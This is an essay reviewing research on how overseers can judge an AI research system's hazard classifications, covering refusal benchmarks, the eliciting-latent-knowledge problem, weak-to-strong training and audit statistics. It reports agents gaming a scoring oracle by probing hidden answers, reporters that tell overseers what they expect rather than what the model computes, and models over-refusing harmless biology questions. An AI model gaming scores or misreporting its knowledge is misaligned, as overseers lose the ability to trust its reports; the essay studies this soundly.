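Systems do better when the hazard is stated in the question. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) assembled 542 prompts to separate biology that a model should explain from biology that it should withhold. The top tier has 249 prompts on a narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the team thinks models should refuse these for almost everyone. The middle tier has 149 prompts on dual-use biomedical work, which could help or harm, and the team would open these to verified scientists. The remaining 144 are biology questions that a model should always answer, including harmless ones about dangerous subjects. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and win consensus approval.

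For an ordinary user, then, a model should refuse the upper two tiers and answer the lowest. Of the 52 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most hazardous prompts, 96.4%, but it also refused 23.7% of the harmless ones, mostly those close to the boundary. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the hazardous prompts. One top-tier theme, which the team keeps secret, accounted for 42 to 45% of the prompts that the four best performers should have refused but answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

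Filters can improve on these questions. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, some weeks after the first run, it refused 73.5% of the hazardous prompts, up from 45.5%, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts hardly changed. Almost all of its refusals now came from a filter, whereas none had in the first run. Over a similar period, GPT-5.5 became 15 points more permissive, so overseers can't assume that a system they tested in spring will refuse the same prompts in summer.

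Wording may still account for some of this success. To make keyword matching less useful, the specialists varied the tone and directness of their prompts and left organism names out of some. But the harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones, so a model could sort many of them by style.

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) controls the vocabulary more tightly. It has 2,400 hazardous questions across 12 disciplines and 600 benign ones. Each benign question reuses the alarming words of a hazardous counterpart but asks about defence, detection or emergency response. Of the 19 standard language models tested, 15 refused the hazardous questions more often than the benign ones, some by a wide margin.

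| System | Hazardous refused | Benign refused | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% | 65.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 8.8% | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 56.7% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 54.7% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | −7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% | −20.3 |

A system that matched only the shared words could not produce o3's 65-point gap. Many current models evidently respond to something beyond vocabulary, which here could be the purpose stated in the question. Purpose is a more useful clue than vocabulary, but it would not help with the mineral, because the research system is trying to develop an industrial material and has no harmful purpose to state. Nearly all the gaps were negative on the BioSecBench-Refusal tasks, where the danger lies in the technical content.

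The results also depend heavily on how the test is built. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a gap of about +73 points on Marshall and colleagues' prompts and −20 on SciHazard, so no single figure describes how well it tracks hazards. Refusal is also an imperfect measure of classification. GPT-5.4 refused fewer than a fifth of SciHazard's hazardous questions, but its answers received the lowest harm ratings of any standard model's. A system can recognise a danger and give a harmless answer, which would be scored as a failure if only refusals were counted.

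### Agents that assess risk as they work

A research system would have to classify methods during a long project, well after anyone has approved the opening request. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, added checks at four points in an automated research process: the user's prompt, the discussion among the AI agents, their use of laboratory tools, and the finished paper. The prompt check can pass a request, reject it, or attach a warning when the research is risky but worth exploring. They also wrote 240 risky research tasks in six fields. On 20 of the biology tasks, the full system rejected 90%, while two earlier systems with only some of these checks rejected 0% and 15%.

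There was no matched set of harmless tasks, so a system that rejected everything would have scored higher still. GPT-4o, the AI model the system ran on, also scored the results for safety, and each rejected task automatically received the top mark. The check on tool use had more modest results. In simulated laboratories, it raised the share of tool calls that followed safety rules from 43.3% to 50.0% for users with no harmful intent, and from 5.8% to 47.5% for malicious users.

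Checking each step in isolation can also miss a danger that arises from a combination of steps. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the same system to keep a running record of risk from the first idea to the final review, on a scale from "safe" to "block", and to examine each tool call in light of the earlier ones. The new verifier flagged 63 of 80 cases in which the older monitor had approved every call separately but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. This is an advance for a research system's overseers, since a new method may consist of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order.

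However, the 63 cases measure agreement with GPT-4o. On a sample of 60 tasks, Swaminathan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's safety scores correlated less closely with human ratings in physics and materials science (about 0.62) than in biology and chemistry (about 0.81). The mineral would fall under physics and materials science. Their system also retrieves its past safety checks by matching keywords, which they acknowledge can miss the same hazard under a different name. So even a system that reasons about a whole project can depend on wording when it selects relevant past warnings.

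Giving a model research tools can also change how readily it refuses. In SciHazard, DeepSeek-R1 refused 53.7% of the hazardous questions on its own but only 12.1% when it ran inside WebThinker, a framework that searches the web and compiles reports. Its refusals of benign questions fell from 54.7% to zero, so the gap between the two refusal rates improved even though wrong permissions rose steeply. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of the hazardous questions on its own and 45.0% as a research agent. Overseers who tested only the underlying model would have overestimated how often the agent would refuse.

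### How often experts agree

All these scores depend on correctly labelled cases, and experienced people disagree a good deal about borderline biology. US policy defines dual-use research of concern as life-sciences research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, gave 18 experienced reviewers this definition and background on four real student projects. Between 8 and 11 reviewers assessed each project, and for some projects their ratings spanned four of the five risk levels. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology with the potential to be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

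None of the four projects involved the organisms, toxins or experiments that would have required a formal review, so they resemble cases that a rule's drafters did not list. The reviewers worked alone, whereas research institutions assess such projects in groups. Discussion might have reduced their disagreement, but Greene and colleagues warn that small groups drawn from such a varied population could still reach different verdicts at different institutions. In a smaller comparison in Godbold's review, three biodefence professionals, each with more than 15 years' experience, judged whether 22 papers on viruses described dangerous gain-of-function work. They agreed on 15 and split on the other seven.

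Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. For SciHazard, three doctoral candidates rated answers to 173 risky questions, spending about an hour and a half on each. Their agreement on overall harm was 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. It rose to 0.811 when they rated how easily someone could carry out the instructions, and to 0.768 when they rated how much the answer added to public knowledge. Li and colleagues then combined the two ratings with a formula, and agreement on the combined score was 0.832. Some of that improvement comes from the formula, which removes one source of disagreement by fixing how much weight each rating carries. Overseers could also break a prohibition into narrower questions, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

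These disagreements affect what the other tests can show. Prompts needed consensus to enter BioTIER, so it probably leaves out many cases on which specialists would disagree, and Marshall and colleagues say their classification still involves subjective judgment. None of these tests contains a set of cases whose correct label is "undetermined". The five-level scale in SciTrace comes closest, but it measures how dangerous a step seems, not whether a rule settles the case.

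### Whether better reasoning would help

Most of these failures may come from crude filters and limited models, and a system capable of new science might understand a hazard better than any system tested so far. Some of the evidence supports this. The models in BioSecBench-Refusal caught a few more hidden dangers when asked to think about them. Wintermute and colleagues expect screening to move from words towards reasoning about the biology, which is also the aim of function-based screening for DNA orders. In SciHazard, o3 separated hazardous from benign questions by 65 points, compared with 39 for the smaller o3-mini.

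Other comparisons go the opposite way. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much wider gap than Claude Opus 4.6, and Fable 5 combined the strongest biomedical performance in its study with by far the most refusals. Neither comparison shows that better reasoning makes a system worse at judging hazards, because companies often put their strictest safeguards on their most capable models. The published results reflect both a model's understanding and its company's policy, so they cannot settle the optimist's claim. A fairer test would switch off the filters and measure whether the same model's gap widened on tasks with hidden hazards as it was given more time to reason. If its refusals of routine work rose just as fast, the extra reasoning would only have made it more cautious.

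A good result on that test would still be hard to apply to new science. Specialists could hide a toxin in a data file and mark the agent's answer only because they already knew it was a toxin. Tests with known answers can show whether a system recognises familiar dangers in unfamiliar wording. The mineral is a new danger, and if the research system is the first to discover it, nobody has an answer to mark against. Knowing the physics would not settle whether the mineral's spread counts as copying, and experienced reviewers disagree on comparable questions even about biology they understand.

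## The gap between what the system knows and what it reports

When nobody outside the system has the right answer, overseers could try asking the system. A research system that can design the new mineral phase can probably also predict how a grain of it would affect the rock it touches, and overseers who learned this could apply the prohibition themselves. Alignment researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that a system uses internally but may not report. It is hard to train a system to report such knowledge if its overseers can't tell a true report from a plausible but false one.

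Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. People in the field usually shorten the title to ELK.

### The predictor and the reporter

In the report's example, cameras and machinery in a vault protect a diamond, and an AI system operates the machinery. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good to them. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might swap the diamond for a fake, and the footage would look the same as if the diamond were safe. But the predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly unless something in its calculations represented the swap.

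The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

This training could produce either of two reporters, a direct translator or a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues describe them by supposing that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The people's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A direct translator finds the diamond among those points and gives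 its location in the people's terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief. If a fake is on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. Training may produce a human simulator without giving it any motive to deceive.

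In the mineral example, the predictor forecasts how materials behave and what instruments will record. The overseers train a reporter to answer whether a thing would spread outside the laboratory, using cases they understand, such as a microbe, a robot that builds robots, a seed crystal in a beaker and a lump of quartz. For the new phase, a direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculation where each grain converts its neighbours, and answers yes. A human simulator predicts what the overseers would conclude from a research report about lattice arrangements and energy barriers, and answers no. In the vault example, the fake makes the footage misleading, but every line of the mineral report could be true and the human simulator would still be wrong, because the overseers would not see what the report implies.

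Let *H(x)* be the verdict the overseers would reach about a method *x* from the evidence they can see. A direct translator's report *M(x)* matches the system's internal verdict *B(x)*, while a human simulator's report matches *H(x)*. The argument for distrusting good training results then has three premises:

1. Overseers can label only the cases they understand.
2. On those cases *B(x)* = *H(x)*, so both reporters give the same answers.
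3. Training has no dependable reason to prefer the direct translator.

Good answers in training therefore do not show that the system will classify new methods truthfully. This does not mean that training will produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject any method for which they can describe one plausible failure. Overseers of a real system would also want to know how likely the failure is.

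### Labelling harder cases

The first premise might not hold if overseers can find trustworthy labels for harder cases. In the vault, a trusted person could operate the machinery, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. In the mineral example, a chemist could prepare a disguised hazard. A reporter that copied an ordinary reviewer would then give wrong answers and score lower.

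Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could simulate a more diligent human. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred would match the operator's label, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

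AI assistants could teach the overseers that physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and do their job as well as possible. Even then, the assistants may fall behind the predictor. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, doesn't have to produce anything a person can follow. A network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. For a given amount of compute, the predictor may therefore use facts that neither the overseers nor their assistants understand. A reporter that simulates the overseers with their assistants would pass every check but fail to report those facts correctly.

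The centre acknowledged a gap in this reply when it reviewed later proposals. Simulating people together with a long chain of AI assistants might be too slow or complicated for training to discover, or the simulated answers might all be correct. Nobody had shown that either was true, so the centre kept the counterexample.

A more speculative proposal is for people to adopt the predictor's model of the world instead of working towards it through ordinary science. They could then label whatever the predictor can foresee. But the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People would then have excellent predictions and no way to say whether the diamond was safe. The overseers of the mineral would have the same trouble with a model that had no category for "copy".

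Overseers of scientific research can sometimes also get labels by running the experiment. For example, they could seal a grain of the new phase in a box of ordinary rock and look inside a month later. The result would determine the label regardless of what they had expected, so a reporter that copied their expectations would score worse when they were wrong. This weakens the first premise. However, a reporter that predicts what the overseers will conclude after the experiment would still get a perfect score. It would differ from the direct translator only when the experiment misled them, for instance because the conversion needs moisture and the box was dry. Some hazards are also too dangerous to test, even in a box.

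### When the labels are wrong

The second premise assumes that the overseers label every training case correctly. If they make mistakes, the human simulator copies them and scores higher than the direct translator. If a system in 1996 had foreseen the second crystal form of ritonavir, which later forced Abbott to withdraw the drug, overseers who labelled the capsules as stable would have penalised the system for reporting that they were not. Real labels will contain some errors, so the second premise, if anything, favours the direct translator.

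### Penalties and their counterexamples

Two reporters that give the same answers may still differ in size, speed or structure, so designers could add a penalty that falls more heavily on the human simulator. Penalising complexity might work for a simple predictor, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a sufficiently advanced predictor the penalty would favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think penalising computing time is more promising, because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. That advantage disappears if the training cases require little reasoning from the simulated person.

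In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. The table gives the main kinds of penalty or reward that people proposed and the counterexample to each.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The human simulator gives one answer whenever the footage is the same | The reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers |
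| Reward answers that help another AI system | True answers carry useful information | The reporter encodes information in arbitrary answers that people can't check |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | The human simulator changes its answer abruptly once tampering becomes invisible | A tiny internal change, like adding "not" to a sentence, can stand for a large change in the world |
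| Penalise the use of many parts of the predictor | The facts may take fewer parts than the whole footage | Sometimes fewer parts settle what people will believe than settle what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The reporter can no longer work out what people would see | The best compression may itself rely on simulating people |
| Alter the state to change one answer, then check that the other answers still make sense | Real causes have consistent effects | The reporter detects the alteration and simulates a person's answers to the hypothetical |
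| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Updating an honest reporter slightly is easier than replacing it | A stronger predictor may adopt an entirely new way of predicting |

The mineral can illustrate the continuity proposal, which calls for similar answers about similar states. Suppose each sample in a series converts its neighbours more slowly than the last, until the conversion is too slow for the overseers' test to detect. A direct translator's estimate of the spread would fall smoothly along the series, while a human simulator's would drop to zero at the first sample that passed the test. Overseers could look for such a drop only if they knew which samples were similar in the system's own terms, and the counterexample is directed at that assumption.

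The proposal to train a series of reporters resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later change is small. The centre objects that some changes may be large. A system that stopped describing crystals by their atoms and began using some new quantity would need a new dictionary all at once, and human simulation might be easier to learn than that dictionary.

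These counterexamples show that none of the proposals comes with a guarantee. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen in practice, since each one assumes a predictor built in an inconvenient way. The centre gave prizes to proposals whose counterexamples needed an extra pessimistic assumption, and the 2021 report gives Christiano's own odds that a worst-case solution exists as perhaps 50%. The third premise therefore still stands as a claim about guarantees, but experiments are needed to find out how strongly ordinary training favours one reporter over the other.

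### Weak teachers and strong students

The best-known experiments of this kind replace the human overseers with a small AI model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. They then measured the share of the performance gap that the weakly taught student recovered:

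*PGR* = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the student's ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and that ceiling. A student that copies its teacher perfectly, as a human simulator would, recovers none of it.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 to classify text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the team also rewarded it during training for confident answers, even where they contradicted the teacher. Training evidently tends somewhat to draw out what a model already knows. Results were worse on the other tasks. On chess puzzles, stronger students of the same teacher recovered a smaller share of the gap, which is a bad sign for supervising a superhuman system. On predicting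 which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

There was also direct evidence that students copied their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it picked up those mistakes, well before it had seen all the training data once. But larger students copied the mistakes less than smaller ones did, though one would fear the opposite.

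Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic for superhuman systems. A future system trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people say, whereas their students had no special practice at imitating small models. Their students had also probably seen similar questions with human-written answers in their original training data, but nobody will have written about the mineral before the research system discovers it.

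Later work has improved the scores but has not removed these doubts. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's performance, which depend mainly on the quality of the teacher and the training objective. It also warns against training too long on weak labels, which is consistent with the earlier experiments.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, with one small open model teaching a larger one. Their best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, for about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, while a second one worked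 on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's judgments well enough, and don't regard the result as a fundamental limit.

The 0.97 is less useful to the overseers of a research system than it looks. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see a score computed from the correct answers. Some worked out hidden answers by switching a single prediction and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues also found agents trying many random starting points and keeping the best. Even agents that never cheated used the score to help choose their methods, and overseers could not compute such a score for new science because they lack the correct answers.

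### Whether a reliable method would prove too much

Some researchers suspect that no training technique could be both safe and useful, because it would give more information than anyone put in. In their argument, adapted to prohibitions, a safe technique never permits a prohibited research method, and a useful one correctly permits at least one method that the overseers can't judge. If a technique did both, the overseers could add its new verdicts to the training set and run it again. If every round succeeded, the process could stop only when it had classified every possible research method correctly, including those whose status depends on what people value. All of this would have come from a finite list of answers about robots, microbes and beakers.

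An example about a pet dog shows why this seems impossible. In the example, an operation turns the dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks normal, but the dog starves because it can no longer digest ordinary food. The same operation would not harm a diamond, nor would simply rotating the dog harm it. To know that "healthy" no longer applies to the mirrored dog, a system has to know what the owner wants for the dog, and no list of answers about ordinary dogs contains that information. The argument is not a proof, because its proponents have found no formal contradiction and have not shown that the repeated process would ever end.

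Critics reply that the proponents assume the result they find surprising. They say nobody should expect every round to succeed once the remaining cases depend on values, and that a good method could return "ambiguous" and stop. Christiano and colleagues limit their own problem to factual questions with clear answers. The proponents respond that a system can recognise an ambiguous case only if it already knows which changes matter to people, as the difference between rotating and mirroring the dog suggests.

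In the mineral case, the critics have the stronger argument on matters of fact. The question of whether a loose grain would convert the rock around it has a clear answer that the overseers don't know, and a method that worked only for such questions would already be valuable. But the argument concerns questions like whether the conversion counts as copying. Overseers would do better to get the facts from the system and apply the prohibition themselves, although they would still have to think of the right facts to ask about. For example, an owner who asked only whether the mirrored dog's organs were normal would get a true answer that didn't help.

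### Automating science or reading the network

A reporter can also report an internal quantity accurately but match it to the wrong word. Training checks only that its answers match the labels, and many ways of matching words to parts of a network would pass. For example, the reporter might match "spreads" to an internal quantity for how fast something multiplies. That would separate a microbe from a lump of quartz, but it would give the wrong answer for a mineral that converts its surroundings slowly.

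This possibility is why some people claim that eliciting latent knowledge reduces to one of two larger projects. Designers could reward the reporter for stating the truth about the world, but then somebody has to discover the truth about new cases, which amounts to automating science. Or they could reward it for correctly describing what the predictor represents, which amounts to automating interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. People who make this claim usually prefer interpretability, because overseers mainly need to learn what the system believes. They suggest training the reporter on the interpretations of human experts in the field. The reporter would then be only as good as those experts, and it would learn their systematic errors.

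The claim goes too far about training, since GPT-4 recovered half the gap from a weak teacher's labels without anyone redoing the science or looking inside the network. It is more convincing about checking, because overseers would need either independent evidence about the mineral or a look inside the system to find out whether the training had worked on the mineral.

Even a correct reading can leave out what matters. In 1763 people had one word, jade, for two minerals that chemists later distinguished as jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that only jadeite served some vital purpose and a plan would turn the jadeite into nephrite. If asked whether the jade would still be there afterward, an honest reporter would say yes. A better reporter would add that this answer leaves out a distinction the questioner has no words for. Overseers who received that warning would have good reason to treat the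 method as undetermined until someone explained the distinction.

### When the system has not recognised the hazard

A perfect direct translator reports only what the predictor has worked out. Burns and colleagues use "honest" for a system that reports what it believes and "truthful" for one whose reports are correct. A system that has failed to recognise a hazard can be honest without being truthful. If it permits prohibited work because it missed the hazard, improving its reporter would not correct the mistake.

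This could happen with the mineral. The research system may have searched for a hard, cheap material and modelled it only as a finished block, so that nothing in its calculations describes a grain lying in the ground. Or it may have calculated how easily the new phase converts the old one, and have records of how dust leaves laboratories, but never have combined the two. Christiano and colleagues treat a system as knowing a fact when, among other things, some feature of its computation reliably tracks that fact and improves its predictions. By that test, a system that has never combined the two facts does not yet know that the mineral will spread.

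Overseers can partly distinguish ignorance from misreporting by asking the system for a prediction that an instrument could check, such as the X-ray pattern of ordinary rock after a month in contact with a grain of the new phase. If the system predicts the new phase's pattern but its reporter's answer is that the material does not spread, the predictor has information that is missing from that answer. If the system predicts the ordinary pattern, there is probably nothing to elicit, and only an experiment would reveal the danger. Asking may also lead the system to make the calculation for the first time, which would be just as useful to the overseers.

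But the people checking the system have to think of the question, and the system has to be able to answer it. An honest system that knew everything Abbott's chemists knew in 1996 would have wrongly called the ritonavir capsules stable.

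## Why a wrong permission can go unnoticed

Abbott learned of its mistake about ritonavir because the capsules failed a dissolution test. A wrong permission may never undergo such a test. For overseers to catch one before the method causes harm, someone has to examine the case and recognise that the classification is wrong.

Review of the mineral could fail in all three ways. Overseers with thousands of discoveries to review may never open a report on industrial minerals. If they do, they may read about lattice arrangements and energy barriers without realising that loose grains convert their neighbours. And if a geologist works this out a year after the dust has left the laboratory, the prohibition has already failed. Suppose auditors examine 10% of cleared methods, recognise 50% of the errors they examine, and finish in time in 80% of those cases. They then catch 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%,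 of the wrong permissions before any harm. Hiring more reviewers raises only the share of methods examined.

### Who notices each kind of error

A wrong ban usually disappoints someone. A chemist barred from using seed crystals, for example, knows what she has lost and can appeal. Her appeal alerts the overseers to the case without an audit, and she can explain the chemistry to them. A wrong permission produces no appeal, and the people it puts at risk may not know that the method exists. The project goes ahead, the material sells, and the records look just as they would if the classification were right.

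This difference shrinks if no person wanted the method. When a research system proposes a method, classes it as forbidden and moves on, a wrong ban leaves only a line in a log. Both wrong bans and wrong permissions could therefore go unnoticed in a heavily automated laboratory.

Appeals can also mislead overseers about which error is more common. Suppose a system makes 50 wrong bans and 50 wrong permissions in a year. Researchers successfully appeal 30 of the bans, and the overseers happen to discover two of the wrong permissions. The overseers now have records of 30 wrong bans and two wrong permissions. If they adjusted the system based on these records, they would make it more permissive, and probably increase the number of wrong permissions that go undetected.

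### Outcomes that exist for only some decisions

Statisticians call a related difficulty the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome needed to judge it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates it with a microlending company he once advised. The company had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved. It could check whether borrowers defaulted on approved loans that an AI system would have refused, but it had no repayment records for loans that the system would have approved and an officer had refused.

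Lending seems to contradict the claim that wrong permissions go unnoticed, because lenders see whether the applicants they approve repay, but not whether those they refuse would have. Similarly, the consequences of a permitted method can in principle be observed, while nobody finds out what a banned method would have done. The chemist can complain about the ban, but she has no results from the banned experiments to support her complaint.

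However, converted rock could go unrecorded for years, unlike a loan, which has a due date and is listed in a ledger. The damage would also be harder to trace than a default, because a cracked foundation has many possible causes. A lender can withstand some defaults while it learns, but society might not be able to withstand even one release of the mineral. Finally, consequences can reveal an error under the harm standard, but no later event will settle whether the word "copy" covered the mineral.

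Selective labels cause more direct trouble when overseers want to replace an old system with a more capable one. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about comparing decisions already in force with those of an untried AI system. Let *D* be the decision in force and *A* the AI system's decision, with 0 for approval and 1 for refusal. If both kinds of error count equally, past data can locate the difference between the two error rates only within a range of width

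2 × Pr(*D* = 1, *A* = 0)

where the probability is the share of cases that were refused in practice but that the AI system would approve. Suppose a new research system would permit methods making up 5% of the total that the old one forbade. It might be wrong about all of them or right about all of them, so the difference in error rates is uncertain by 10 percentage points. Overseers would particularly want to know about these methods, because a more capable system is most useful where it can show that an old ban was mistaken.

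The range narrows if two reviewers' decisions are in force at once, because some outcomes can be observed only under the more lenient reviewer. In research, though, observing them would mean allowing some methods that the stricter reviewer considers forbidden.

Statisticians need stronger assumptions to get a single figure instead of a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome was observed is unrelated to what the outcome was. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A research system violates the first assumption if it sorts methods by considerations missing from the records. A prohibition violates the second by design, because it is meant to give certain methods no chance of going ahead, which leaves no outcomes to observe.

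### What a clean audit can rule out

Overseers don't have to wait for consequences. They can draw a random sample of cleared methods and have auditors review the classifications. Suppose for now that the auditors recognise every error they see, and that they review *n* methods and find none. If a share *p* of all cleared methods are wrong permissions, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

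(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* applies the same reasoning to a hospital that admitted 100 patients with possible heart attacks to ordinary wards, without remote heart monitoring, and saw no harm. The risk could still be as high as 3% according to the formula.

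For a research system, 300 clean audits put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of wrong permissions, which allows 100 among 10,000 cleared methods. If there were 100, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about one time in 20. To rule out smaller numbers with the same confidence, overseers would need many more clean audits, about 2,600 for ten wrong permissions among the 10,000 and 9,500 for a single one.

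All of this assumes perfect auditors. If they recognise only a share *s* of the errors they examine, the bound rises to about 3/(*ns*).

| Errors that auditors recognise | Upper bound after 300 clean audits | Wrong permissions possible among 10,000 | Clean audits needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 100 | 300 |
| Half | 2% | 200 | 600 |
| One in ten | 10% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One in a hundred | About 100% | Nearly all | 30,000, more than there are methods |
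| None | No bound | Any number | No number is enough |

An experiment on people checking a chatbot gives some idea of how low *s* can be. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 people four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot they knew was usually right. When tested beforehand, the chatbot had answered exactly one of each person's four questions wrong. On those 192 questions, people reached the right answer 72 times, or 37.5%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people found contradictions in what it told them, worked out the answer from its replies, or did both.

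If auditors recognised errors at the rate of 72 in 192, there could still be about 270 wrong permissions among 10,000 after 300 clean audits. At the stricter rate of 40 in 192, there could be 480. These participants were recruited online and spent about seven minutes on each question, so trained auditors with more time should do better on methods they understand.

An average value of *s* can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose auditors always recognise errors of a familiar kind, which make up nine tenths of the total, and never recognise the rest. Their overall *s* is 0.9, but no number of clean audits can show that unfamiliar errors are rare. The mineral is an unfamiliar case if its report is written in quantities the auditors have never used. They could review all 10,000 methods and still approve it. A second auditor would help only if she could recognise errors that the others miss.

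The formula also assumes independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A system that mistranslates "copy" once may wrongly permit every method based on the same discovery. If 300 audited methods came from only 60 discoveries, and the methods from each discovery were either all correctly permitted or all wrongly permitted, the audit would amount to 60 trials and the bound would be 5%.

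### Tests with known answers

Overseers can estimate *s* by planting wrong permissions in the auditors' queue. If they plant 50 and the auditors find 30, *s* is about 0.6 for errors like those. The estimate covers only errors that somebody understood well enough to construct.

Sandwiching applies the same idea to a whole method of oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed it from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researchers choose a task at which an AI model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people have to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. The experts mark the result only after the ordinary people are convinced that they have succeeded. If the method failed, the researchers revise it and try again. In this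 arrangement, people who know the right answer examine the work and find the mistakes before they have consequences outside the laboratory. Overseers of new science may have none of these advantages.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people chatted with a model while answering difficult exam questions. People scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% at best, and people using the model scored 75%. The published estimate for experts was 90%. The improvement was encouraging, but even when the participants' combined vote reached the highest level of confidence, it was wrong on about one question in five.

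The experiment was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers also excluded two of the ten participants for doing so well without the model that they hardly counted as non-experts.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the gain. On the examination questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this. But if the explanation is right, the gain should shrink as models learn to answer the questions that only people can answer now.

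In their own experiment with the chatbot, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to know much about. People using the chatbot scored 71%, while the chatbot alone scored 75%. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read a model's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online, but ended up about as accurate as the model. Their research made them more confident in its answers even when those answers were wrong, apparently because they took support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion.

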